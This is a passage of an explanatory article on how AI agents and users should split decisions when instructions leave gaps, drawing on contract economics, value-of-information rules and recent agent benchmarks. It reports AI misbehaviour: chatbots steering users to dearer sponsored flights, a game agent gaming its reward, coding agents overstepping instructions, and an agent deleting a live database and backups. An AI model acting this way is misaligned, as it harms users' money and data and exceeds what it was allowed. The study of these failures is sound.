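# Allocating decision authority between AI agents and users when goals are underspecified

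## What an underspecified goal leaves to be decided, and by whom

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as searching the web, sending email, editing files or paying for things. People give these agents tasks in a sentence or two, which rarely conveys everything they care about, so the agent, the user or both must decide the rest. Economists have long studied the same problem among people, such as employers and employees, shareholders and managers, or clients and contractors. They call the party being acted for the principal, and the party who makes decisions and acts on the principal's behalf the agent. With AI agents, the principal is usually the user.

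Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for three nights for a conference in another city, "close to the venue and not too expensive". The agent can read her calendar and email, and it has her credit card. It finds two hotels that could both fit her request. One is five minutes' walk from the venue and costs €210 a night, or €170 if she pays in full now and gives up the right to cancel. The other is twenty-five minutes away by tram and costs €140 a night, with free cancellation.

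Her goal is underspecified because the instruction, even in context, fits several courses of action that she would not value equally. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses a similar definition and stresses the role of context. The same words can be clear enough in one setting and not in another. If her last ten bookings were all within walking distance of the venue, there would be much less doubt about what "close" means. The options must also differ in value to her. The agent has to pick a floor too, but if she does not care which, that choice can do no harm.

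| What the request leaves open | Kind of gap | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| How much a shorter journey is worth per night | Preference | With the user |
| Whether quiet or breakfast matters to her | Preference | With the user |
| When the first session starts, and whether trams run by then | Fact | Programme and timetable |
| Whether the organisers have a discounted block of rooms | Fact | Conference website |
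| What her employer will reimburse | Fact | Travel policy, perhaps in her email |
| Whether the agent may pay €510 that she cannot get back | Permission | With the user |

Only the user can say what a shorter journey is worth to her, and she may not know until she sees the prices. Facts don't depend on her judgment, and the agent can often find them more easily than she can. But even if the agent knew every relevant fact and was fairly sure that she would accept the €170 rate, it would still need her permission to commit her money irreversibly.

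*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation between evidence and authority into a system that checks an agent's bookings and purchases before they go through. The system looks up missing evidence and goes to the user for missing authority. For example, a current quote is good evidence that a fare is $120, but under a price cap of $100 the agent has no authority to pay it until the user raises the cap. A loss that nobody has discussed needs its own approval. If using a $500 non-refundable certificate for a $348 fare would forfeit the other $152, the user must first agree to that loss.

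Other researchers classify the gaps differently. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks, distinguishes missing goals, constraints, inputs and context, based on how agents failed on 33 benchmark tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares fully described tasks with versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is missing or ambiguous, and finds that the effects differ by type. Gaps in the goal cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, though in some of those runs the agent had only paused to request information. With gaps in context, agents used an extra 66,600 tokens on average without improving their success. Gaps in constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. That last pattern is the worrying one for permissions because the finished product looks fine, and a user may not notice that a booking is non-refundable until she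 has to cancel it.

Missing facts can be just as hard to spot. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves the word "underspecified" for a request that poses a clear problem but omits facts needed to solve it, and calls a request "ambiguous" when it is unclear what the user means. Ambiguity tends to show in the wording, as it does with "close", but an omitted fact does not, and users can seldom tell what the model lacks.

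### Ignorance and conflict

Suppose the user would pay up to €100 a night extra to be within walking distance. The near hotel costs €70 more at its flexible rate, so she is €30 a night worse off if the agent books the one by the tram. An agent could make that booking because it wrongly estimated that she cared mostly about price. It could also do so despite an accurate estimate of her preferences, because the company that runs it earns a commission from the tram hotel.

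The guessing agent's loss is an ignorance gap, which arises because the agent does not know what the user wants and disappears once it has a correct answer. With the commission, the loss comes from a conflict of interest (economists also say bias), because the agent aims at something other than what the user wants, even when it knows what that is. One can separate the two, at least in a thought experiment, by telling the agent everything about the user's tastes and seeing how much of the loss remains. The user herself cannot tell them apart, because in both cases she sees a hotel by a tram stop.

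Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, measured conflict in a setting where ignorance could hardly be the trouble. They asked 23 language models to recommend one of two flights. The flights were otherwise equivalent, but one cost almost twice as much and came from an airline that paid the chatbot's owner a commission. The owner's standing instructions suggested favouring such airlines without insisting on it. Eighteen of the models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. No clarifying question would have helped here, since nobody needs to ask a traveller whether she would rather pay less for the same thing. Nor did knowing more about the user reliably help her: the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor. (One can read that charitably, as reluctance to overcharge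 people who can least afford it.)

Changing the order of work did help. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment but had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-source models, and from 53.0% to zero across two from OpenAI. The request added no information about the user's tastes. It may work less well when the agent's owner gives it firm orders instead of hints, but it is the right sort of remedy for a conflict of interest. So are disclosure, limits on what the agent may choose, and leaving the decision to the user. The remedies for ignorance are questions, searches and a better record of what the user likes. The wrong remedy can do harm. Tight limits make a loyal but ignorant agent much less useful, and giving a biased agent frank answers may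 only help it sell to the user.

The AI literature uses "misalignment" for both honest misreadings and malicious behaviour, which causes some confusion. She and colleagues use it only for honest misreadings. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, instead defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. By that definition, the agent that guessed wrong about the tram was aligned.

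### Why instructions stay incomplete

The user should sometimes write a longer request, but she could not write a complete one. Economists have a well-developed account of why, which began with employment. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) explains that the parties to a sales contract fix beforehand what the seller will do, while a worker under an employment contract agrees to let the employer choose the task later. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) quotes Simon's condition that the employer's choice must fall within the worker's "area of acceptance".

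Letting one party choose the task later adds flexibility but risks abuse. *Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) measured both effects in a laboratory experiment. Pairs of participants could contract for one of three tasks, and the best choice depended on conditions they learned only after signing. The payoffs imply an average joint surplus of 100 points if the pair fixes the best single task in advance, and 160 if the right task is chosen afterwards. Under an open-ended contract, however, the employer could also demand the task that brought him the most revenue, which was so costly to the worker that their joint surplus averaged only 80. When partners were strangers in every round, employers demanded that task about half the time, workers grew reluctant, and the share of open-ended contracts settled near 40%. The share was over 80% when participants could recognise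 each other from one round to the next.

The roles are partly reversed in the hotel booking, because the user gives the orders but also accepts choices she has not seen. The same trade-off applies. Latitude lets the agent respond to prices and timetables she did not know when she wrote her instructions, but it also exposes her to bookings she would have refused. The experiment covers only the danger from conflicts of interest, though an agent that misjudges what she wants can do the same damage without gaining from it.

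Later economists asked what happens when a contract does not cover a situation. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman realized in 1983 that real contracts are badly worded and omit important things. The critical question is therefore who has the right to decide about whatever is missing, which they called the residual control or decision right. In Hart's example, a power company builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter, but the contract does not mention it. The mine's owner decides what to dig and can therefore charge the company heavily for cleaner coal. If the company had bought the mine, it could have ordered the cleaner coal to be dug. Similarly, the hotel request does not mention cancellation terms. If the agent holds the card and can complete the booking,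 it in effect holds the residual right, whether or not anyone intended that.

According to VoxEU's account of Hart's career, an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led him largely to abandon residual control rights in his recent work. They had shown, roughly, that parties who can foresee what outcomes will be worth to them may be able to write a contract as good as a complete one, even if they cannot describe the outcomes in advance. This is a serious problem for the theory as an explanation of why firms exist, but it matters less here because a person booking a hotel is not expected to design an elaborate contract first.

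*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies these ideas to machines. It argues that a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour and so determines what it pursues, is an incomplete contract between designer and machine, and that its gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

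The reasons they give for such gaps fit the hotel request well. The user did not think of cancellation terms, listing every preference would have taken longer than booking the room herself, and some of what she likes in a hotel is hard to put into words. She may also have sensibly left the price open until she could see what was on offer, much as firms sign a loose contract and plan to renegotiate. Only this last reason makes incompleteness desirable in itself. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the contract view to language models and treats the written principles that some developers use in training as terms of an internal contract.

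A designer's ignorance can lead to a conflict of interest between designer and machine. A human agent has interests of her own, whereas a machine has, in principle, only the goal its designer gave it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the designer leaves something out and the machine pursues the flawed reward, the two are at odds in the same way as an employer and a self-interested employee.

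### What fills the gaps between people

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then encounters a vase in its path. Its reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes walks around the vase. She knows that courts, employers and neighbours would hold the breakage against her, and she would probably feel bad about it, so she treats avoiding the vase as an unwritten term of her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see this influence from outside the contract as the most important difference between the two cases. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that legal penalties of this kind fall on human agents and not on software.

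A list of norms would not be enough. The mover should perhaps let the vase break if the boxes hold medical supplies for trauma patients, but perhaps not if those patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing down every such exception is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conclude that designers must build machines that can work out which actions people in a given community would condemn.

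Language models have since learned many ordinary human expectations from text, so the vase is a less telling example than it was. How much they have learned is unclear. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on requests with unstated requirements, such as "Delete old documents to free up space", where the user plainly does not want to lose active projects or files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. But the test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figure does not show how often agents err in everyday use.

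Local customs are harder for an agent to learn. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer agent among others that shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. A newcomer with only a memory of earlier rounds largely failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a leading model. Adding components designed to infer norms helped considerably but unevenly, and agents that learned the rule also copied pointless habits that nobody enforced. Because the rules were deliberately arbitrary and the main newcomer was a small model, the result is more relevant to whether an agent would learn a custom of the user's office, such as never staying anywhere grander than one's boss, than to whether it knows that guests dislike noise.

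### The agent's options

When an agent notices a gap, it can do one of five things. It can act on its best guess, booking the near hotel because most people at conferences like to walk. It can search the tram timetable, the travel policy or her old bookings. It can make a clarification request, asking the user for missing information before or while it acts. It can propose an action, such as booking the near hotel at €170 with no refund, and wait for approval. Or it can return the decision to her by sending both hotels with their prices and terms.

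Which option is suitable depends on the gap. Searching her email may reveal what she likes but will seldom authorize the agent to spend €510, and asking her about tram times wastes a question. An answer about preferences is not permission either, since she may say that she would rather walk without agreeing to pay now. Asking and proposing also differ in who makes the final choice. The agent may still choose after asking a question, with better information, whereas the user decides whether to accept a proposal. She then keeps what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide. But because she is considering only the one option the agent has selected, much of the real authority, or effective control, may pass to the better-informed agent.

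All of this assumes that the agent has noticed there is a choice to make. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to incomplete queries into three groups: answering without recognising the gap, stating an assumption and continuing, or asking. The first was the most common response for every agent in the study. A stated assumption is also a guess, but a more useful one, because a reader who sees that it is wrong can ask for another report. Stating it helps less if the agent has already acted on it, for example by paying for a hotel.

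The best option depends partly on the stakes, meaning what the user loses if the agent chooses badly. In the case above, that is €30 a night, or far more if the tram makes her miss her own talk. Reversibility can matter as much. With free cancellation, the agent can book first and let her object later, but the €170 rate rules this out. Both factors have to be weighed against the drawbacks of asking her, which include the minute it takes to reply, the interruption to whatever she was doing, and the chance that the room sells while the agent waits.

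Who should decide also depends on who has the relevant information. An agent booking a hotel may have the prices and the tram timetable, but the user knows about her bad knee. *LHAW* scores each removable piece of a task for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. Asking the user is most useful when a piece is both critical and hard to guess. Conflicts of interest complicate these judgements. If the agent's owner earns a commission on one of the hotels, the party deciding whether to ask the user about her preferences has a reason not to.

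## When a question to the user is worth its cost

When an agent has no conflict of interest with the user, the remaining danger is that it doesn't know what the user wants. Asking can fix this but takes up the user's time, so the agent has to judge whether the answer is likely to be worth the interruption.

Suppose its best reading of her request is right with probability p. If it acts on that reading and turns out to be wrong, she loses L. A question costs her c in time and distraction, and she answers it correctly. Acting at once then has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, while asking costs c whatever she replies. The agent should therefore ask when

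(1 − p)L > c.

In the hotel case, say the agent thinks there is a 70% chance (p) that "close" means walking distance. The wrong hotel would leave the user €40 (L) worse off over the whole stay, and she would pay €5 (c) to avoid an interruption. Guessing costs her (1 − p)L = €12 on average, so the agent should ask. If her past bookings raise p to 95%, guessing costs only €2 and the agent should go ahead. Guessing and asking cost the same when p = 1 − c/L, which is 87.5% here.

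How confident an agent should be before acting without asking depends on how much a mistake would cost the user and how much the question would cost her. If booking the wrong hotel would cost her €90, the agent should ask unless it is more than 94% sure. If a mistake would cost €40 and the question would cost €15 because it would interrupt a talk she is giving, the agent should ask only when it is less than 62.5% sure.

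In decision theory, the €12 is the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. This value depends on how the answer could change the decision. If both hotels serve breakfast, asking whether she wants it may remove some doubt about her tastes but cannot affect the booking, so the question is worth nothing.

The best action also may not fit the most likely reading. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she cares mostly about price, but she would lose €200 if she needed to be close and missed her talk because of the tram. Booking the tram hotel has an expected loss of €60 (0.3 × 200), and booking the near one has an expected loss of €28 (0.7 × 40). An agent that cannot ask should book the near hotel, and a question is worth up to €28.

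### Cheap mistakes and unreliable answers

Free cancellation makes a wrong booking much less serious. If the user can spot the mistake and have the agent rebook for €10 worth of trouble, guessing at p = 0.7 costs her €3 on average, which is less than the €5 question. The agent should book first. This works only if she notices in time. When she notices with probability d and rebooking costs R, the expected loss from guessing becomes

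(1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L].

With the same figures, asking is again better if she has less than about a 78% chance of noticing. An agent that books first should therefore tell her plainly what it assumed.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026) built a system that compares asking first with acting and accepting a correction later. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users. When these users could correct an unsuitable answer, the system asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with every other method tested. The simulated users were instructed to correct any answer that missed their meaning, so the result may not carry over to people who skim answers.

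Users also give wrong answers, perhaps because they misread the question or have forgotten the policy. If an answer is right with probability t and the agent follows it, asking is worthwhile when (t − p)L > c. At p = 0.7, asking a user who is right 90% of the time is worth the €5 cost because it gains €8, but asking one who is right 80% of the time gains only €4.

Suppose a request has only two possible readings, and the agent is 95% sure of one. If a user who is right 90% of the time contradicts it, Bayes' rule still gives a 68% chance that the agent's reading is correct. Her answer could not change which choice looks best, so the question has no value as information. She may still have the right to make that choice, even if her judgement is worse than the agent's.

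### From LookOut to language models

Computer scientists were weighing the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting users long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to arrange meetings mentioned in the messages. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help.

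Let p be the probability that the user wants help, B the benefit of acting when she does and H the harm of acting when she does not. Acting is better than doing nothing when pB > (1 − p)H, which means p is above H/(H + B). Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than a wanted one, so the option to ask creates two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two and acted above the higher one.

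Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, so the agent needs to be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the agent fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut could also do part of the job. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. An agent booking a hotel might similarly hold a room without paying for it.

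LookOut had only one goal to guess about, whereas a request to a language-model agent may have many possible meanings. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a language model a set of possibilities and have it estimate how likely each one is. For each possible question, the model predicts the answers and works out how each would change its estimates. If V is the expected value of the best action available, then

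value of a question = average V after the answer − V now,

where the average weights each answer by its probability. The agent asks the question with the highest value, provided that value exceeds the cost.

Two guessing games tested this approach. Each question took 0.05 points off the score, while naming an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a patient correctly earned 10. In one pair of examples, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence asked 17 questions about the animal but only nine about the patient, and got the diagnosis wrong. The value-of-information agent named the animal correctly after eight questions. It asked 13 about the patient and changed its diagnosis as it did so.

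In 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question cost, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative. It did badly when the question cost was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96 points, against zero for asking nothing. If its probabilities had been accurate, questions that passed the test would not have lowered its score on average, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' confidence predicted their accuracy less well on diagnoses than on animals.

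*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the blanks an agent must fill in before it can use a tool. A booking tool might need a hotel, a rate and dates. The agent scores each question by how much it should raise the chance of filling in everything correctly, minus a penalty for asking about the same blank again. Knowing the permitted values can make a question unnecessary. If only one Alex in the user's contacts has a work number, "call Alex from work" is clear enough.

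On ambiguous tasks with GPT-4o, Suri and colleagues' agent got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The most accurate alternative got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. But their agent asked 1.08 questions on average even when the request left nothing out. Its score also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so the method ignores the L in the basic rule. For example, picking the wrong floor would count the same as picking a non-refundable rate.

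Other systems choose whichever question most reduces their uncertainty, whether or not the answer would change what they do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this approach with value of information on their factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty-reducing methods scored about the same but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks, their system even satisfied about six percentage points more of the users' preferences than an agent that always asked. None of the three papers tested its method on live users, and all had to assume the cost of a question.

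### Searching while the question waits

The basic rule leaves out that an agent can also look for the answer itself or continue with the rest of the task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models both options, first for one agent and then for several that share one user.

Suppose the agent needs to know how much the user's employer will reimburse. The travel policy may be in her email, or the agent may have to ask her. Meanwhile, it can compare tram times, which do not depend on the reimbursement limit. Wang and colleagues divide time into periods, in each of which the agent can search once, do one unit of such independent work, or wait. It can also send a question, which stays open until the user answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The task ends when the agent has both finished the independent work and learned the missing fact.

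| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Chance that the records contain the answer | 0.6 |
| α | Chance that one search finds it, if it is there | 0.5 |
| s | Cost of a search | 0.1 |
| w | Cost of each period of delay | 1 |
| a | Chance that the user is available in a given period | 0.5 |
| κ | Cost of sending her a question | Varies |
| η | Cost of her answering it | 1 |

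(The paper uses p for r and c for s.)

Every failed search makes it more likely that the answer is not in the records at all. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = rα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − r + r(1 − α)ᵏ].

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, whether or not the answer is there. In the example, the next search has a 30% chance of success at the start, 21% after one failure and 4% after four.

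Suppose the agent has sent its question, has no other work left, and the user is away. It should search again if

q(k)(η + w/a) > s.

A successful search saves the user the effort of answering, η, and ends a wait that would otherwise last 1/a periods on average, at a cost of w per period. In the example these savings total 3, so a search that costs 0.1 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. The next search has a 4.3% chance of success after four failures and a 2.2% chance after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth failure.

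This condition omits κ, the cost of sending the question, because the agent has already incurred it. Before the agent asks, κ strongly affects how long it should search. It should ask immediately if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would after asking, because even a late success avoids the large cost of interrupting the user.

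### Why a good agent may ask more

It would be natural to expect an agent with other work to do to leave the user alone for longer. Wang and colleagues show that it may do better to ask sooner. In their illustration, a single search settles whether the answer is in the records. A search costs 0.1, while a period's delay, sending a question and answering one each cost 1. The user is available half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the records hold the answer. Their formulas give the following expected costs:

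| Work that does not need the answer | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has no other work to do, it should search first and ask the user only if the search fails. A unit of other work adds an average of 0.50 periods of delay to this plan, because half the time the search succeeds and the agent then needs another period to do the work. Asking first adds only 0.25 periods, because an available user answers while the agent works. The work then causes delay only if she is away and the agent's search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. Asking first therefore becomes the better plan, and the chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

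Letting agents withdraw questions can also give the user more questions to answer. Suppose the agent had to stop searching once it asked, as some interfaces require. With one unit of work, it would search first, at a cost of 3.60, because asking would give up a good chance of finding the answer itself. If it can withdraw the question, it can ask immediately and search whenever the user is away, at a cost of 3.55. The user again answers 75% of the time instead of 50%. Finishing sooner lowers the cost by 0.75 and searching less lowers it by 0.05, while the additional questions and answers add 0.75.

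That is a small net gain, and it depends on the weight given to her attention. If sending a question counted as 2 instead of 1, the agent should go back to searching first. If an operator set this weight too low, agents would finish sooner but interrupt users too often.

The effects also occur in other cases. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers from the user in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined. Allowing withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting, and in 19% to 40% of them it also increased the number of answers. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore not enough, alone, to judge how well it uses someone's attention.

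### Several agents and one person

People increasingly run several agents at once. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that have stopped to wait for the same person. One is asking which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While she answers one, the other has to wait. Whether a question is worth asking therefore depends partly on how much it delays other tasks.

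Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone always gives the best order when the user answers the highest-scoring question first. Their example has three tasks with no other work left and a user who is always available but answers one question per period.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
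|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 against 6.135. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, for 7.360 against 7.650. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score computed for each task separately can't give the right order in both.

When C is also waiting, the user does better to answer B before A, because one agent can search while she answers another. If she starts with A, the search for B will probably fail, leaving both B and C in the queue. If she starts with B, the search for A will probably succeed, leaving only C. Without C, the risk of keeping urgent task A waiting outweighs the advantage of clearing B.

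But such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third changed which of the other two should come first in 2.0% and changed the best overall decision in 0.8%. A simple ranking will often be good enough for choosing which question to answer next, but agents can't use it to decide when they should keep searching and leave the user free for others.

For that, Wang and colleagues calculate a pairwise price of shared attention. This is the extra expected cost that two tasks incur because they share one person, compared with each having a person of its own:

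price of a pair = cost when sharing − cost of the first alone − cost of the second alone.

Suppose neither agent can find its answer by searching or has other work to do. The user should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait an extra 1/a periods on average, where a is the fraction of periods in which she is available. The added delay cost is the lower of the two agents' delay costs per period, divided by a. If she is available half the time and the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, the added cost is 1/0.5 = 2.

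Finding the best plan for many tasks is impractical because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks, but one or two tasks are much easier to solve exactly. The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) therefore estimates the future cost of a group by adding up the cost of each task alone and an adjustment for each pair. In each period, it picks the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost. This plan is optimal when no more than two tasks still lack information. Once no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the minimum.

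Adding up pairwise estimates can miss a bottleneck among three or more tasks. For example, if ten agents each have two more periods of other work and the user is always available, she could answer any two questions before the agents need the answers, so every pairwise estimate is zero. But she could not answer all ten in time. PCP guards against this by having her answer a question whenever it estimates no difference between answering now and later.

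### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, varying the amount of other work, the user's availability, and the cost and success rate of searching. The cases were small enough for them to compute the lowest possible cost exactly.

| Rule | Average cost above the minimum | Largest excess | Average saving from using PCP instead |
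|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Each agent plans as if it had the user to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from each agent weighing searches against questions sensibly for its own task. Taking the other tasks into account usually adds little when there are only three or four, but it matters more as the number grows. In simulations with 48 tasks, PCP saved 12.1% compared with agents that planned separately. Always asking did reasonably well when the user was always available, at 6.3% above the minimum, but was 60.1% above it when she was available only a quarter of the time.

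In the case study, each language-model agent had a purchasing job: choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver by a deadline the manager had not stated. The agent could look for the deadline in sets of documents that included outdated versions and drafts, or ask a scripted manager. Wang and colleagues ran four tasks at a time, with ten such groups in each of four settings. PCP had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two of the other rules when the manager was always available and searching was expensive.

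Coordination had its clearest effect when the manager was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. Each search had a 24% chance of success, and success would save a single agent 4.5, with 0.5 for the answer and 4 for the expected wait. A search was therefore worth only 1.08 to that agent, less than it cost, so agents planning separately never searched and sent the manager all four questions. Under PCP, each group averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions, because finding one answer also left the manager free for the other agents. The average saving was 11.2%. It varied widely depending on when the manager was available, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

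The agents in this study recognised all 91 successful searches and correctly rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the deadline. The savings therefore came entirely from better timing and coordination, and the study offers little evidence about what happens when agents misread what they find. Every agent also knew from the start which fact was missing, whereas in practice agents may not notice that anything is missing.

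The model also assumes that every answer from the user and every successful search is correct. PCP also requires estimates of how likely the records are to contain an answer, how likely a search is to find it and how often the user is available. Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates in 144 of the four-task cases. Its average excess cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the worst single case reached 10.26%. That happened when PCP underestimated the user's availability, a condition under which agents that planned separately did better on average. The model also treats the user's availability in each period as independent of the last and allows only one answer per period. A user who checks in twice a day and answers all her messages at once would need a different schedule.

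The model's largest omission is that the agent can never act on a guess. It must search or ask until it knows the answer, so the model cannot be used to work out when a guess would be good enough. The basic rule can be used for that, but it leaves out searching, waiting and everyone else's questions. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the model so that the agent can act on a guess, though it may have to redo the work later. In the hotel case, the agent could then book the refundable room, leave its question open, and switch hotels if the user says she would rather take the tram.

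## Whether current agents notice gaps and ask useful questions

The rules for asking and searching assume that an agent knows something is missing. But an agent has to notice the gap, ask a question that will fill it, and use the answer. An agent booking a hotel might not realise that "close" is ambiguous. It might realise this but ask about breakfast, or learn that the user has a bad knee and book the hotel by the tram anyway. The booking is wrong in all three cases, so a success rate can't show which ability the agent lacks.

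*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the three abilities separately. The study took 500 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from real software projects and used GPT-4o to reduce each to a short summary. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full issue and saying so when the issue lacked the information. The six models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

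### Noticing that something is missing

To test whether agents notice gaps, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the agent either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. Ideally, it would always ask when given the summary and never when given the full issue. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions, from permission to ask if anything was unclear to a statement that asking was critical to success.

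| Model | Accuracy, mild encouragement | Accuracy, strong encouragement | Summaries it did not ask about (strong) | Full issues it asked about (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 51% | 94% | 4% |

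Llama and Qwen both scored near the 50% expected from random guessing, Llama because it asked about almost everything and Qwen because it never asked. When the instructions did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Even the good scores may overstate the models' ability to notice gaps. The summaries were much shorter than the full issues and usually lacked code and error messages, so an agent could have told them apart without working out what it needed to know.

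Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied the instructions more finely. They wrote 32 instructions for each of 69 software operations jobs, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. The instructions combined four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of precision about its target, and two levels of "blast radius" (how far the damage from a mistake could spread). For each job, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had done the intended job, changed the wrong object or done more than necessary. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

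Across five combinations of model and software, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague targets had the largest effect. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were, and in 75.1% the agent changed something it should have left alone. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the context and went ahead. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, reducing correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%, because a precise target often made the intended action clear.

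The amount of damage an action could do made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the blast radius was small and 64.0% when it was large. Under the ask-or-act threshold, a larger possible loss should make an agent ask at a lower level of doubt, so this result fits the threshold poorly. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when they can see a specific piece of missing information. If there are three old branches, an agent can ask which one the user means, but danger alone does not give it such an obvious question. Agents did ask more as the target became vaguer. As the intended action became vaguer, however, the asking rate for Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 rose to 63.1% and then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level, perhaps because there was no longer anything definite to ask about.

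By the same logic, an agent might ask which hotel the user prefers but not whether she minds a non-refundable rate. The experiment is limited because it signalled danger only through the wording and mostly tested small models that newer ones have since overtaken. But the failure also happens outside experiments. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups.

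### The software around the model

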